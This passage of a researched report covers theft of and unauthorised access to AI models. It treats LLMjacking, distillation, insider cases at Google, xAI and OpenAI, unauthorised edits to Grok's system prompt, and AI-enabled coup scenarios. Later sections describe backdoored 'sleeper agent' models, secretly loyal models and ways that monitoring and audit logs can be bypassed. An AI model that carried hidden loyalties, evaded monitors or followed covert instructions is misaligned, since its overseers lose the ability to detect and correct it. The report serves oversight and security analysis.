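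The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft said that members then began speculating about who the unnamed defendants were and blaming one another, and that some wrote to its lawyers to accuse other members. In February 2025, Microsoft amended the complaint to name four men, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

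These are one side's allegations in a civil case. Still, the case shows how investigators can pursue resellers, who need a website, a way to reach customers and a steady supply of keys, and leave traces with each. The process is slow, though. Microsoft took about seven months to name anyone after it discovered the activity, while the stolen keys in Mandiant's cases ran up huge bills in hours.

### Distillation

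A user who wants to keep a model's abilities permanently can try distillation, which means training a second model (the "student") on answers from the first (the "teacher"). The two may have completely different designs.

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google popularised distillation in 2015 as a way to make a company's own models smaller. They trained a small "student" model on a larger "teacher" model's probabilities for every possible answer. A paid chatbot usually returns only the text of its answer, which contains much less information, so an outside distiller has to collect more answers or choose the questions more carefully.

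Distillers are often paying customers who break the terms of service, which commonly forbid using a model's answers to build a competing model. According to SecurityBrief US, Google says coordinated campaigns against its models now occur regularly, some with more than 100 million prompts covering text, images, audio and video. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account might not have stood out. In September, US government agencies named six Chinese companies in a distillation advisory, which is a warning rather than a court finding.

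Researchers disagree about how much ability a student model gains from its teacher. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models were about as good as ChatGPT. But on tests of knowledge and reasoning, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied answers covered well. They mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style. The team concluded that starting with a better model would help more than further imitation.

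Later results were more favourable to distillation. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. One of these did better than a model of the same size whose reasoning DeepSeek had trained by trial and error. DeepSeek owned R1, though, and could use its full written reasoning. Developers of closed models often hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, partly to make copying harder.

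How much a company gains by distilling a rival's model depends heavily on the model it starts with. In another experiment from early 2025, known as s1, researchers led by Niklas Muennighoff at Stanford took a capable open-weight model and trained it on just 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. The model's results on competition mathematics improved sharply. A thousand examples can't teach a model mathematics from scratch, so it must already have had most of the ability and learned to apply it with longer reasoning. A company that distils a leading model may also be gaining only the last part of an ability it had mostly built itself, so the number of prompts it sent doesn't establish how much it gained. Both sides also have an interest in the answer, because an American developer can use a high estimate to argue for restrictions on its competitors, and an accused company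 would rather credit its own engineers.

Companies ran the known large campaigns, according to the developers and agencies that have described them. The cost helps to explain this. At Mistral's price of $2.10 per million tokens, 100 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $210,000, and the leading closed models cost several times as much. The distiller also needs a good starting model, a large number of chips and engineers who can train on them. An individual could do this on a smaller scale. The s1 training run took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre chips, which anyone can rent, but it improved one kind of reasoning and did not reproduce Gemini.

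### What remains when access ends

The three practices look alike while they are happening, because in each one someone sends questions to a model and receives answers. They differ greatly in what the taker still has after the owner stops the activity.

| Practice | How the owner ends it | What the taker still has |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a restricted model, as with Mythos Preview | Disables the login and changes the address | The answers, and knowledge of how the developer hosts its models |
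| LLMjacking | Cancels the keys and removes any accounts the intruder created | Money from subscribers, the answers, and any data or passwords copied along the way |
| Distillation | Bans the accounts | A working model with part of the teacher's ability |

Saved answers are usually of little use to someone who wanted a working assistant and has lost access to the model. Mythos Preview is an exception because it is good at finding software flaws. If it finds a flaw in a widely used program, the description stays valuable until the program's maker repairs the flaw, even if Anthropic closes the user's account an hour later. The Discord group says it asked the model for websites, but another group with the same access could have left with a list of flaws.

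A reseller depends on continued access much more than the others do. When a victim cancels a key, Jet Night has nothing to sell until it gets another. Quick detection therefore hurts the business, though it may only shift the charges to the next company with a key exposed on GitHub.

The owner of a distilled model can train it further or publish it. Its main weakness is that it becomes outdated. Without access to the teacher model's successors, the owner can't copy their new abilities, and the ability already copied becomes less unusual as other developers catch up.

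Intruders who gain unauthorised access can also steal the model itself. SecurityBrief US reports that in a healthcare case Mandiant investigated, attackers stole drug research and the organisation's own AI model, then threatened to publish the material unless they received a ransom.

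## How far have insiders and small teams got inside AI companies?

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential plans for the company's AI supercomputers for almost a year. More recently, small teams of outsiders have taken only days to get into internal systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. No public evidence shows that any of them reached the stored weights of a leading model.

### Ding's files from Google

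Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs large models. He copied files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the indictment summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that they raised the figure to more than 1,000 in an expanded indictment in 2025. At trial, they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages.

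The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft* does not mention model weights among them. Someone with the files would know a lot about building a machine to train models without having a model.

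Ding wanted to build such a machine. In June 2022 a Chinese startup offered to make him its chief technology officer, and by May 2023 he was running his own company, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document cited experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

Google took about 19 months to discover the copying. Prosecutors alleged that Ding changed the format of the material before uploading it, which got it past the software Google uses to spot confidential files leaving its network. They also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance in December 2023, while Ding was in China. According to the indictment, Google questioned him that month about a more recent upload, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google found the earlier uploads only after learning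 that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It told the FBI within days, and officers searched his home on 6 January 2024, according to The Wire China. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official, told the magazine that Ding was more blatant than people in similar cases. An insider who kept quiet about the files might have gone undetected for much longer.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000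 in restitution. He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). The fine was $25,000 according to NDTV Profit, but $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. No one has proved that anything was built from the files. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding never used them, passed them on or tried to sell them. But in October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, saying Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in the theft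 of trade secrets or benefited from it, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). No court has tested that administrative decision.

### Allegations against two other engineers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li on 28 August 2025. In its xAI's *Complaint* (2025), the company accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating California's computer-access law and committing fraud. It alleges that he copied files on 25 July, the day he sold about $7 million of xAI shares, and resigned three days later to join OpenAI, according to Particle News' *xAI sues ex-engineer over alleged Grok trade-secret theft linked to OpenAI job*. xAI also claims that Li admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present, as Bloomberg Government's *X.AI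 Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports.

Musk said on X that Li had uploaded the "entire codebase". Li was one of xAI's first 20 employees and could see the code of its chatbot, Grok, and the designs of its models, according to NTD's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Chinese Engineer, Who Joined Competitor OpenAI, for Theft*. The reported allegations concern code and research, not model weights.

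A judge issued a temporary restraining order against Li after finding that xAI was likely to succeed on its trade-secret claim, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI*. That finding is a forecast, because judges issue such orders early in a case, often before the defendant has answered in full. xAI also sued OpenAI. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit for the second time, finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). She reasoned that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Her ruling does not settle what Li took or whether he used it.

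In the most recent case, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder on 30 September 2026, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October, federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, and charged him with illegally using a device to intercept conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's leaders met in the room and briefed government officials there. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026), prosecutors say the meetings often covered research and product plans, and that Alfozan had no permission to use the room.

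OpenAI believes the recorder had been in the conference room for about two days. The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near it almost a dozen times in September, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Investigators also cite a bag found on 5 October that held his wallet, identification and a similar recorder. They allegedly found that a chatbot account tied to his spouse had been used to ask for help building a recorder.

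These are allegations, and prosecutors have not said why Alfozan wanted the recordings. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence both described the case as a foreign threat, but his lawyer denies any foreign plot. The charge also covers an attempt, so a conviction would not prove that the device recorded anything useful. OpenAI says it currently has "no indications" that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

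### Three researchers at OpenAI

A hacker entered OpenAI's internal forum in early 2023 but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models, the New York Times reported. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI at the time, later warned its board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

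In July 2026, three researchers from the security startup Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code repository in less than 72 hours. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding and reporting security flaws. They started at OpenAI's public discussion forum, then used a flaw in the company's sign-in system to take over current employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts. One of these accounts gave access to the repository, as well as to email and the company's Slack, a workplace chat service. To prove they had been in the repository, they opened a harmless pull request, a proposal to change the code. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that they then stopped, and that they say they neither studied nor downloaded the source code.

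The test cost less than $3,000 in AI use and took a few hours of the researchers' time, according to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaw within 14 hours and paid a $6,500 reward, which covered only the sign-in flaw because the forum was outside the bounty programme. The usual description of the intrusion as an authorised test is therefore more accurate for the sign-in stage than for the earlier forum stage.

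The money and time this took were close to those of the second-lowest of RAND's five levels of attacker, which is one capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. Hacktron used a version of Claude Opus 5 with looser restrictions for approved security researchers, which a criminal might not have. An earlier model, Opus 4.8, had failed at the same job, so a team that couldn't do this in spring might have been able to by summer.

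### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral is a months-old security startup founded by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. It tested Anthropic under Anthropic's bounty programme and reported its findings in early October 2026. Its researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then used AI agents to target the third-party software that Anthropic, like many companies, uses for sales and administration. The agents found a way in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

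Cathedral accessed meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held basic account records and contact details for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral did not reach customers' messages, Claude's answers, source code or weights, according to Inc. Russia, citing the Washington Post. Anthropic disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed that the flaws were fixed, and found no sign that anyone else had used them. It also informed federal officials, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*.

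The two companies largely agree about which systems Cathedral entered, but disagree about how much it matters and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Cathedral presented its findings as a warning that ordinary business software can undermine even technically advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the consequences for national security and had broken the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. That doesn't address the complaint about disclosure, because a tester can read very little data and still fail to report some of what it did.

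Cathedral benefits from this kind of alarm because it sells cybersecurity to companies and the American government. It has raised $160 million, and its investors value it at $1.4 billion. An unnamed senior administration official told the Post that if a new company could get in, Chinese organisations would probably have little trouble. But three federal agencies had recently signed contracts with Cathedral, so the official's government was a customer. Anthropic also has reasons to play the incident down, since it is preparing to sell shares to the public.

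Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI startup Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He considered them serious and said Anthropic could have done much better, according to Infobae. He also said that connecting outside applications to internal systems is a problem for the whole industry. Stamos is the closest to an independent reviewer in this case, though Cognition competes with Anthropic in AI coding tools. His criticism concerns how Anthropic manages its suppliers' software and doesn't contradict the company's statement that its code and weights were safe.

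That statement is also credible because Cathedral would have gained much publicity from reaching source code or weights, and press accounts of its report contain no claim that it did. Anthropic's reassurance about its monitoring is less convincing. The company said it had noticed "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had cut off access the same day, but by then the agents had opened the transcripts and salary records.

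### How close did they come to the weights?

Infobae describes each AI developer as two companies in one. The first builds models under tight security, while the second pays salaries and chats on Slack, using the same tools as any other business. In Infobae's account, intruders get in through the second. This describes the Cathedral case well and the others more loosely. It fits Hacktron least well, because a private code repository belongs to the part of the company that builds the models.

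These cases show that small teams can reach AI companies' business systems and code, but they provide very little information about how well a company's weight storage would withstand a determined thief. The intruders made little attempt to reach the models, so Infobae goes too far when it suggests that the models' protections stopped them. Hacktron stopped on purpose, the recorder could pick up only conversation, and Ding wanted plans for a supercomputer. Only Cathedral's failed attempt on Anthropic's own software offers evidence of a stronger barrier, and that attempt lasted a few days.

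Stolen credentials are the most plausible way to get from one to the other. In the first Fireworks AI breach, for example, intruders used internal credentials to reach customers' incomplete models. Employees sometimes paste passwords into chat messages, so searching a company's Slack might turup credentials for a more sensitive system. But if the stolen account doesn't have permission to read the weights, the intruder has to find another that does.

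**Code** can be even more useful to an attacker, because a malicious change accepted into a company's software may run on machines that handle models. Hacktron only proposed a change, and at most companies another engineer has to approve a change before it takes effect. But an attacker with a hijacked employee account might get a small change past a busy reviewer, especially if the reviewer trusts the account's owner.

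**Messages and personnel records** mostly help an intruder decide what to do next. They may reveal a system's name and who has permission to use it. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview reportedly worked out its location from leaked information like this. Salaries and job offers could also help someone choose an employee to bribe or deceive. Most companies would treat these records as a privacy matter, but an AI developer's records also identify some of the people who can reach its models.

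Business software may get less protection because protecting it brings little prestige. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until September, said alignment work (making models behave as intended) carried more status at the company than everyday cybersecurity. He said this left practical defences underfunded, and that commercial pressure made it hard to be careful. Hayes also reports, in *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Exposes Leaks in America's Prized AI Secrets*, that researchers at OpenAI think its security has since improved considerably. Infobae blames competition more directly, arguing that securing the sales software takes time away from building the next model. Robinson's account deserves more weight because he worked at OpenAI, although he describes only that company.

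### Can secrets be worth as much as weights?

xAI claimed in its suit that Li's move could hand a competitor "billions in R&D dollars and years of engineering effort", as The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI* reports. A company asking for an emergency order has every reason to choose a high figure. The Ding case points the other way. His standard sentencing range was zero to six months, and federal guidelines tie the range for theft largely to the victim's loss. A range that low suggests that the court attributed little measurable loss to the copying, probably because nobody had shown that the files were put to use. Chhabria considered the range too lenient for what Ding had done.

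For most private people, model weights are worth far more than research secrets, unless they know a buyer for the secrets. Ding's plans were for a system of ten thousand chips, which would cost about $300 million at $30,000 each, a rough price for a data-centre chip at the time. A hobbyist could do nothing with those plans, but might be able to run a compressed copy of a stolen model on rented machines within a day.

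A rival developer may gain more from stealing a training method than from stealing a model checkpoint. It already has the chips and engineers to use the method, which can improve every model it builds afterwards, whereas a stolen checkpoint loses value whenever a better model comes out. The theft of a method is also easier to conceal, because an engineer may arrive at the same idea independently, while a copied model's answers might reveal its origin.

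Secrets are also much easier to smuggle out than model weights. Even at a generous 250 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages come to 500 megabytes, about a thousandth the size of a 4-bit model with a trillion parameters. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, told an audience in Toronto that developers need to be able to defend both their models and their algorithms from theft, which he thinks they cannot yet do adequately.

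## Could one person take command of a company's central AI system?

Someone who can direct the models inside an AI company already has the newest model and the chips to run it, while a thief who copies a model still has to find chips. There is no public record of anyone taking command of a leading developer's internal systems for private ends. But xAI admitted twice in 2025 that someone had changed the instructions of its public chatbot, Grok, without approval. Researchers have also described how a person with much more access could use a future system to seize political power.

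### What command of an internal system provides

AI developers use their own models before they sell them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this **internal deployment** in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study for Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. They define it as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it, and they expect companies to keep some of their most capable models entirely for internal use.

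An internal model may have fewer safeguards than the public version and wider access to the company's tools. Companies also use these models for their most valuable work, especially the research that produces the next model. A person who directs such a system can therefore also influence the models that follow it.

An engineer who could quietly assign 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster to a private project would have free use of 1,000 chips, which would cost about $30 million to buy at $30,000 each. The company would also pay for the electricity and repairs.

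People can have different degrees of command over a company's AI system. One engineer may be able to edit a model's standing instructions, while another can widen its permissions or retrain it. An executive may be unable to do any of this personally but can order others to do it, and is much harder to lock out.

### Two unauthorised changes to Grok

Changing a chatbot's standing instructions, called the system prompt, can affect every conversation at once and doesn't require retraining the model. In February 2025, users of the social network X found a new line in Grok's prompt, which xAI lets anyone read. It instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to Fortune (2025). Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change on 23 February, The Decoder (2025) reports. He said an employee who had come from OpenAI had made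 it without asking for confirmation. According to eWeek, he added that the employee had seen negative posts on X and wanted to help, that code reviewers had missed the change, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes the episode as brief.

The next change came at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, when someone altered the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. The new prompt directed it to give "a specific response on a political topic", according to xAI, as quoted by Gizmodo. For a few hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one from a baseball podcast about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). When a user asked why it kept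 raising the subject, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to.

xAI said the next day that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock, according to SpaceDaily. xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes.

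A review that nobody could skip would have prevented the May change if the reviewer had objected. It might not have helped in February, when reviewers apparently missed a chance to stop the edit. Publishing the prompt was more clearly useful, because users caught the February change by reading the prompt. The promised monitoring worked less well. In July 2025, one of xAI's own updates led Grok to post antisemitic replies, and the company later said the faulty code had been active for about 16 hours.

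Neither unauthorised change gave anyone control of xAI's chips or training. Both came to light quickly because Grok answers in public, where anyone can compare its replies. An altered internal model might have only a few dozen human users, and some of its work might go straight to other AI systems.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

The most detailed argument about larger abuses is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025 through the research organisation Forethought. They consider future AI systems that are more broadly capable than people. They argue that anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to obey and officials to process orders, and that some of these people may refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do all this work, a leader would no longer need those people's consent.

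The authors describe three ways this could happen:

- **Singular loyalty.** A head of state or military commander replaces staff with AI systems that obey the leader personally, even when an order is illegal. The leader might do this openly, using the authority of the office.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone at an AI company trains a model to serve that person secretly while behaving normally in tests. The government buys the model and installs it in military equipment. If the company also uses the model to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
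- **Exclusive access.** A company automates its own research and gets far ahead of its rivals, but only a few people can use its strongest model. They run many copies of it as strategists, hackers and weapons designers, and gain power until they can take over.

A person in charge of a company's central AI system could use exclusive access to a strong model to plant hidden loyalties in the models the company sells.

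Stix and colleagues focus on why outsiders might not notice. The leading company can use its models to extend its lead, which gives it a reason to keep the best ones to itself. Progress could then speed up inside the company while its public products changed little. They consider this undetected build-up of power one of two main dangers of internal deployment. The other is that a model pursues its own aims while the company relies on it for research.

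Some experimental evidence suggests that an AI model could have a hidden loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), another Anthropic-led group gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

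These experiments show that a developer can plant a trigger and that auditors need deep access to find it, but not that anyone can make a model reliably loyal to one person. Inserting bad code whenever a prompt contains a certain year is a simple behaviour. A secretly loyal model would have to recognise when to act in situations it wasn't trained for, and hide its loyalty until then.

The wider argument also faces objections. Exclusive access is much less useful if a rival has a similar model a few months later, and the leading developers' models are currently close in capability. Humans still control most of the world's armed force, so a person at an AI company would depend on governments choosing to automate it. Anyone who relied on AI to take power would have to trust it completely, because a system with aims of its own could use the opportunity to take power itself.

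The model might also refuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should behave and directs it not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning is similar to that of Davidson and his co-authors, in that the model is supposed to act as a check, as a reluctant soldier or official does. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. More importantly, someone who controlled training could retrain a model to stop refusing.

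A coup led from inside an AI company therefore looks remote with today's systems. Smaller abuses require much less capability. For example, an executive with unmonitored access to a strong hacking model could use it to spy on a competitor, even if the model were far from able to run an army.

### Who approves internal use, and who would know?

The published rules leave at least four gaps, and even an honest company could have all of them. First, it is often unclear who may authorise a new internal use of a model. A company may hold a formal meeting before it releases a model to customers, but let a team leader connect it to internal systems months earlier. Stix and colleagues recommend written policies that grant tiered access based on what each person's work requires.

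Companies also keep logs of what their models do, but these restrain a manager only if someone the manager can't fire reads them. If the monitoring team reports to the person whose use it monitors, it may find a problem and have no one else to report it to.

An executive could also bypass review, or simply have a change approved through it. xAI blamed an employee for the February change and an unnamed person's unauthorised edit for the one in May. If the head of a company wants such a change, one subordinate can submit it and another can approve it, and the records will show an ordinary edit. Platformer notes longstanding questions about whether Musk or his lieutenants have interfered with Grok's answers for political reasons. A rule against unauthorised changes can't settle that question, because an owner's instruction would count as authorised.

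Finally, a company may not have to tell anyone outside how it uses its AI internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments and the public generally lack basic information about internal use, because most legal duties begin when a company releases a system. Internal use also doesn't attract the public complaints that companies often respond to. However, the law may cover more internal use than companies assume. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and European Union and found that a court could read "deploy" to include internal use in most of them.

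### Two-person approval and logs that nobody can edit

A simple remedy is to require two people to approve any important action, such as changing a prompt, starting a training run or widening a model's permissions. If the software enforces this rule, an engineer can't take these actions alone. Armed forces apply a similar rule to nuclear weapons.

The main objection to requiring two people's approval is that the two are rarely independent. Suppose each reviewer misses one bad change in ten. Two reviewers who judge separately will both miss only one in a hundred, but if one usually trusts the other's judgement, the rate stays close to one in ten. When the same executive can promote or dismiss both reviewers, a second signature adds little protection against that executive, so one of the two would have to answer to someone else, such as the board. Speed is also a problem, because people can't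 approve thousands of actions by AI agents one at a time and can approve only the general kinds of action an agent may take.

Companies can also keep logs whose entries no one can change or delete. An outside party can hold a copy of each day's log, or just a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if someone altered the log later. Senior staff then couldn't rewrite the record after an investigation began.

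Such a log contains only what the company's systems send to it, so an administrator who could run a model on unmonitored machines would leave no entries. A large company would also log so much that it will probably use AI to do most of the reading. If that AI is a copy of the model under suspicion, both could have the same hidden loyalty. A model from another developer would be more independent, but the company would have to give a competitor's product access to its most sensitive records.

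Stix and colleagues propose an internal team to supervise daily use and a board to oversee deployment decisions. They also want companies to give selected government agencies a description of each powerful model before using it internally. The team and board would help against a rogue engineer, but the notice to government matters more against a chief executive, because the executive does not employ the people who receive it.

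### Outside evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use.

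Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to examine confidential material and report their conclusions. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own scheme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. METR's terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Apollo's come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

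| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company hardware, office space, and internal systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have them | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Substantive talks only with pre-approved staff unless OpenAI is brought in; no internal Slack |
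| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's scheme also bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction is a serious weakness for detecting misuse by a senior manager, because the first evidence would probably be an employee's account, and OpenAI would decide whether to confirm it.

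Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, considers the four organisations good choices but says the terms do not meet Altman's promise. The other engagements are also narrow. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

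Employees may hesitate to talk even when the rules allow it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC story carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni, who co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, an employee who suspects an executive has to consider the dismissals before approaching an evaluator.

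Evaluators also depend on the companies that give them access. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluation work, and that the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. METR is more independent because it can publish over Anthropic's objections, though Anthropic still chose it.

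The largest gap is that neither scheme, as announced, makes an evaluator responsible for checking how senior staff use the models. Apollo's task at OpenAI is to find out whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model that carried out a chief executive's secret orders might pass, since its behaviour would match the intentions of the person in charge. Apollo could still come across suspicious training data, and METR's broader access at Anthropic includes the company's practices.

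### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page document, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new legal requirement.

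The companies agreed to four layers of oversight. They will monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team, and then an independent external auditor or evaluator, will check that this monitoring works, and an independent committee of each company's board will oversee the whole process. OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

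The auditor's independence depends largely on the company because, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*, the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method. The signatories will instead meet regularly to agree on standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the auditor clause a loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells AI audits, so tighter standards could bring it business. But her question is fair, because a company unhappy with a strict auditor could hire a more lenient one the next year and still keep its promise.

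Of the four layers, only the board committee sits above the chief executive. Its main weakness is that a board can lose a confrontation with the chief executive even when it has formal authority over them. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors.

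## What can a private person do with a stock of models?

How much work a private person can get from a model's weights depends on the chips they can buy or rent. Someone with one machine gets no more done in a day with fifty models than with one good model.

### The hardware for one large model

Anyone may download Mistral Large 4, for example, which has 1.05 trillion parameters. Running it at a useful speed requires enough chips to hold all the weights in their own fast memory. NVIDIA's H100, for years the standard data-centre chip, has 80 GB of this memory. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1,050 GB and need at least 14 H100s (1,050 ÷ 80 = 13.1). At 4 bits they take up 525 GB, which fits on 7, but the published 4-bit file is 610 GB and needs 8.

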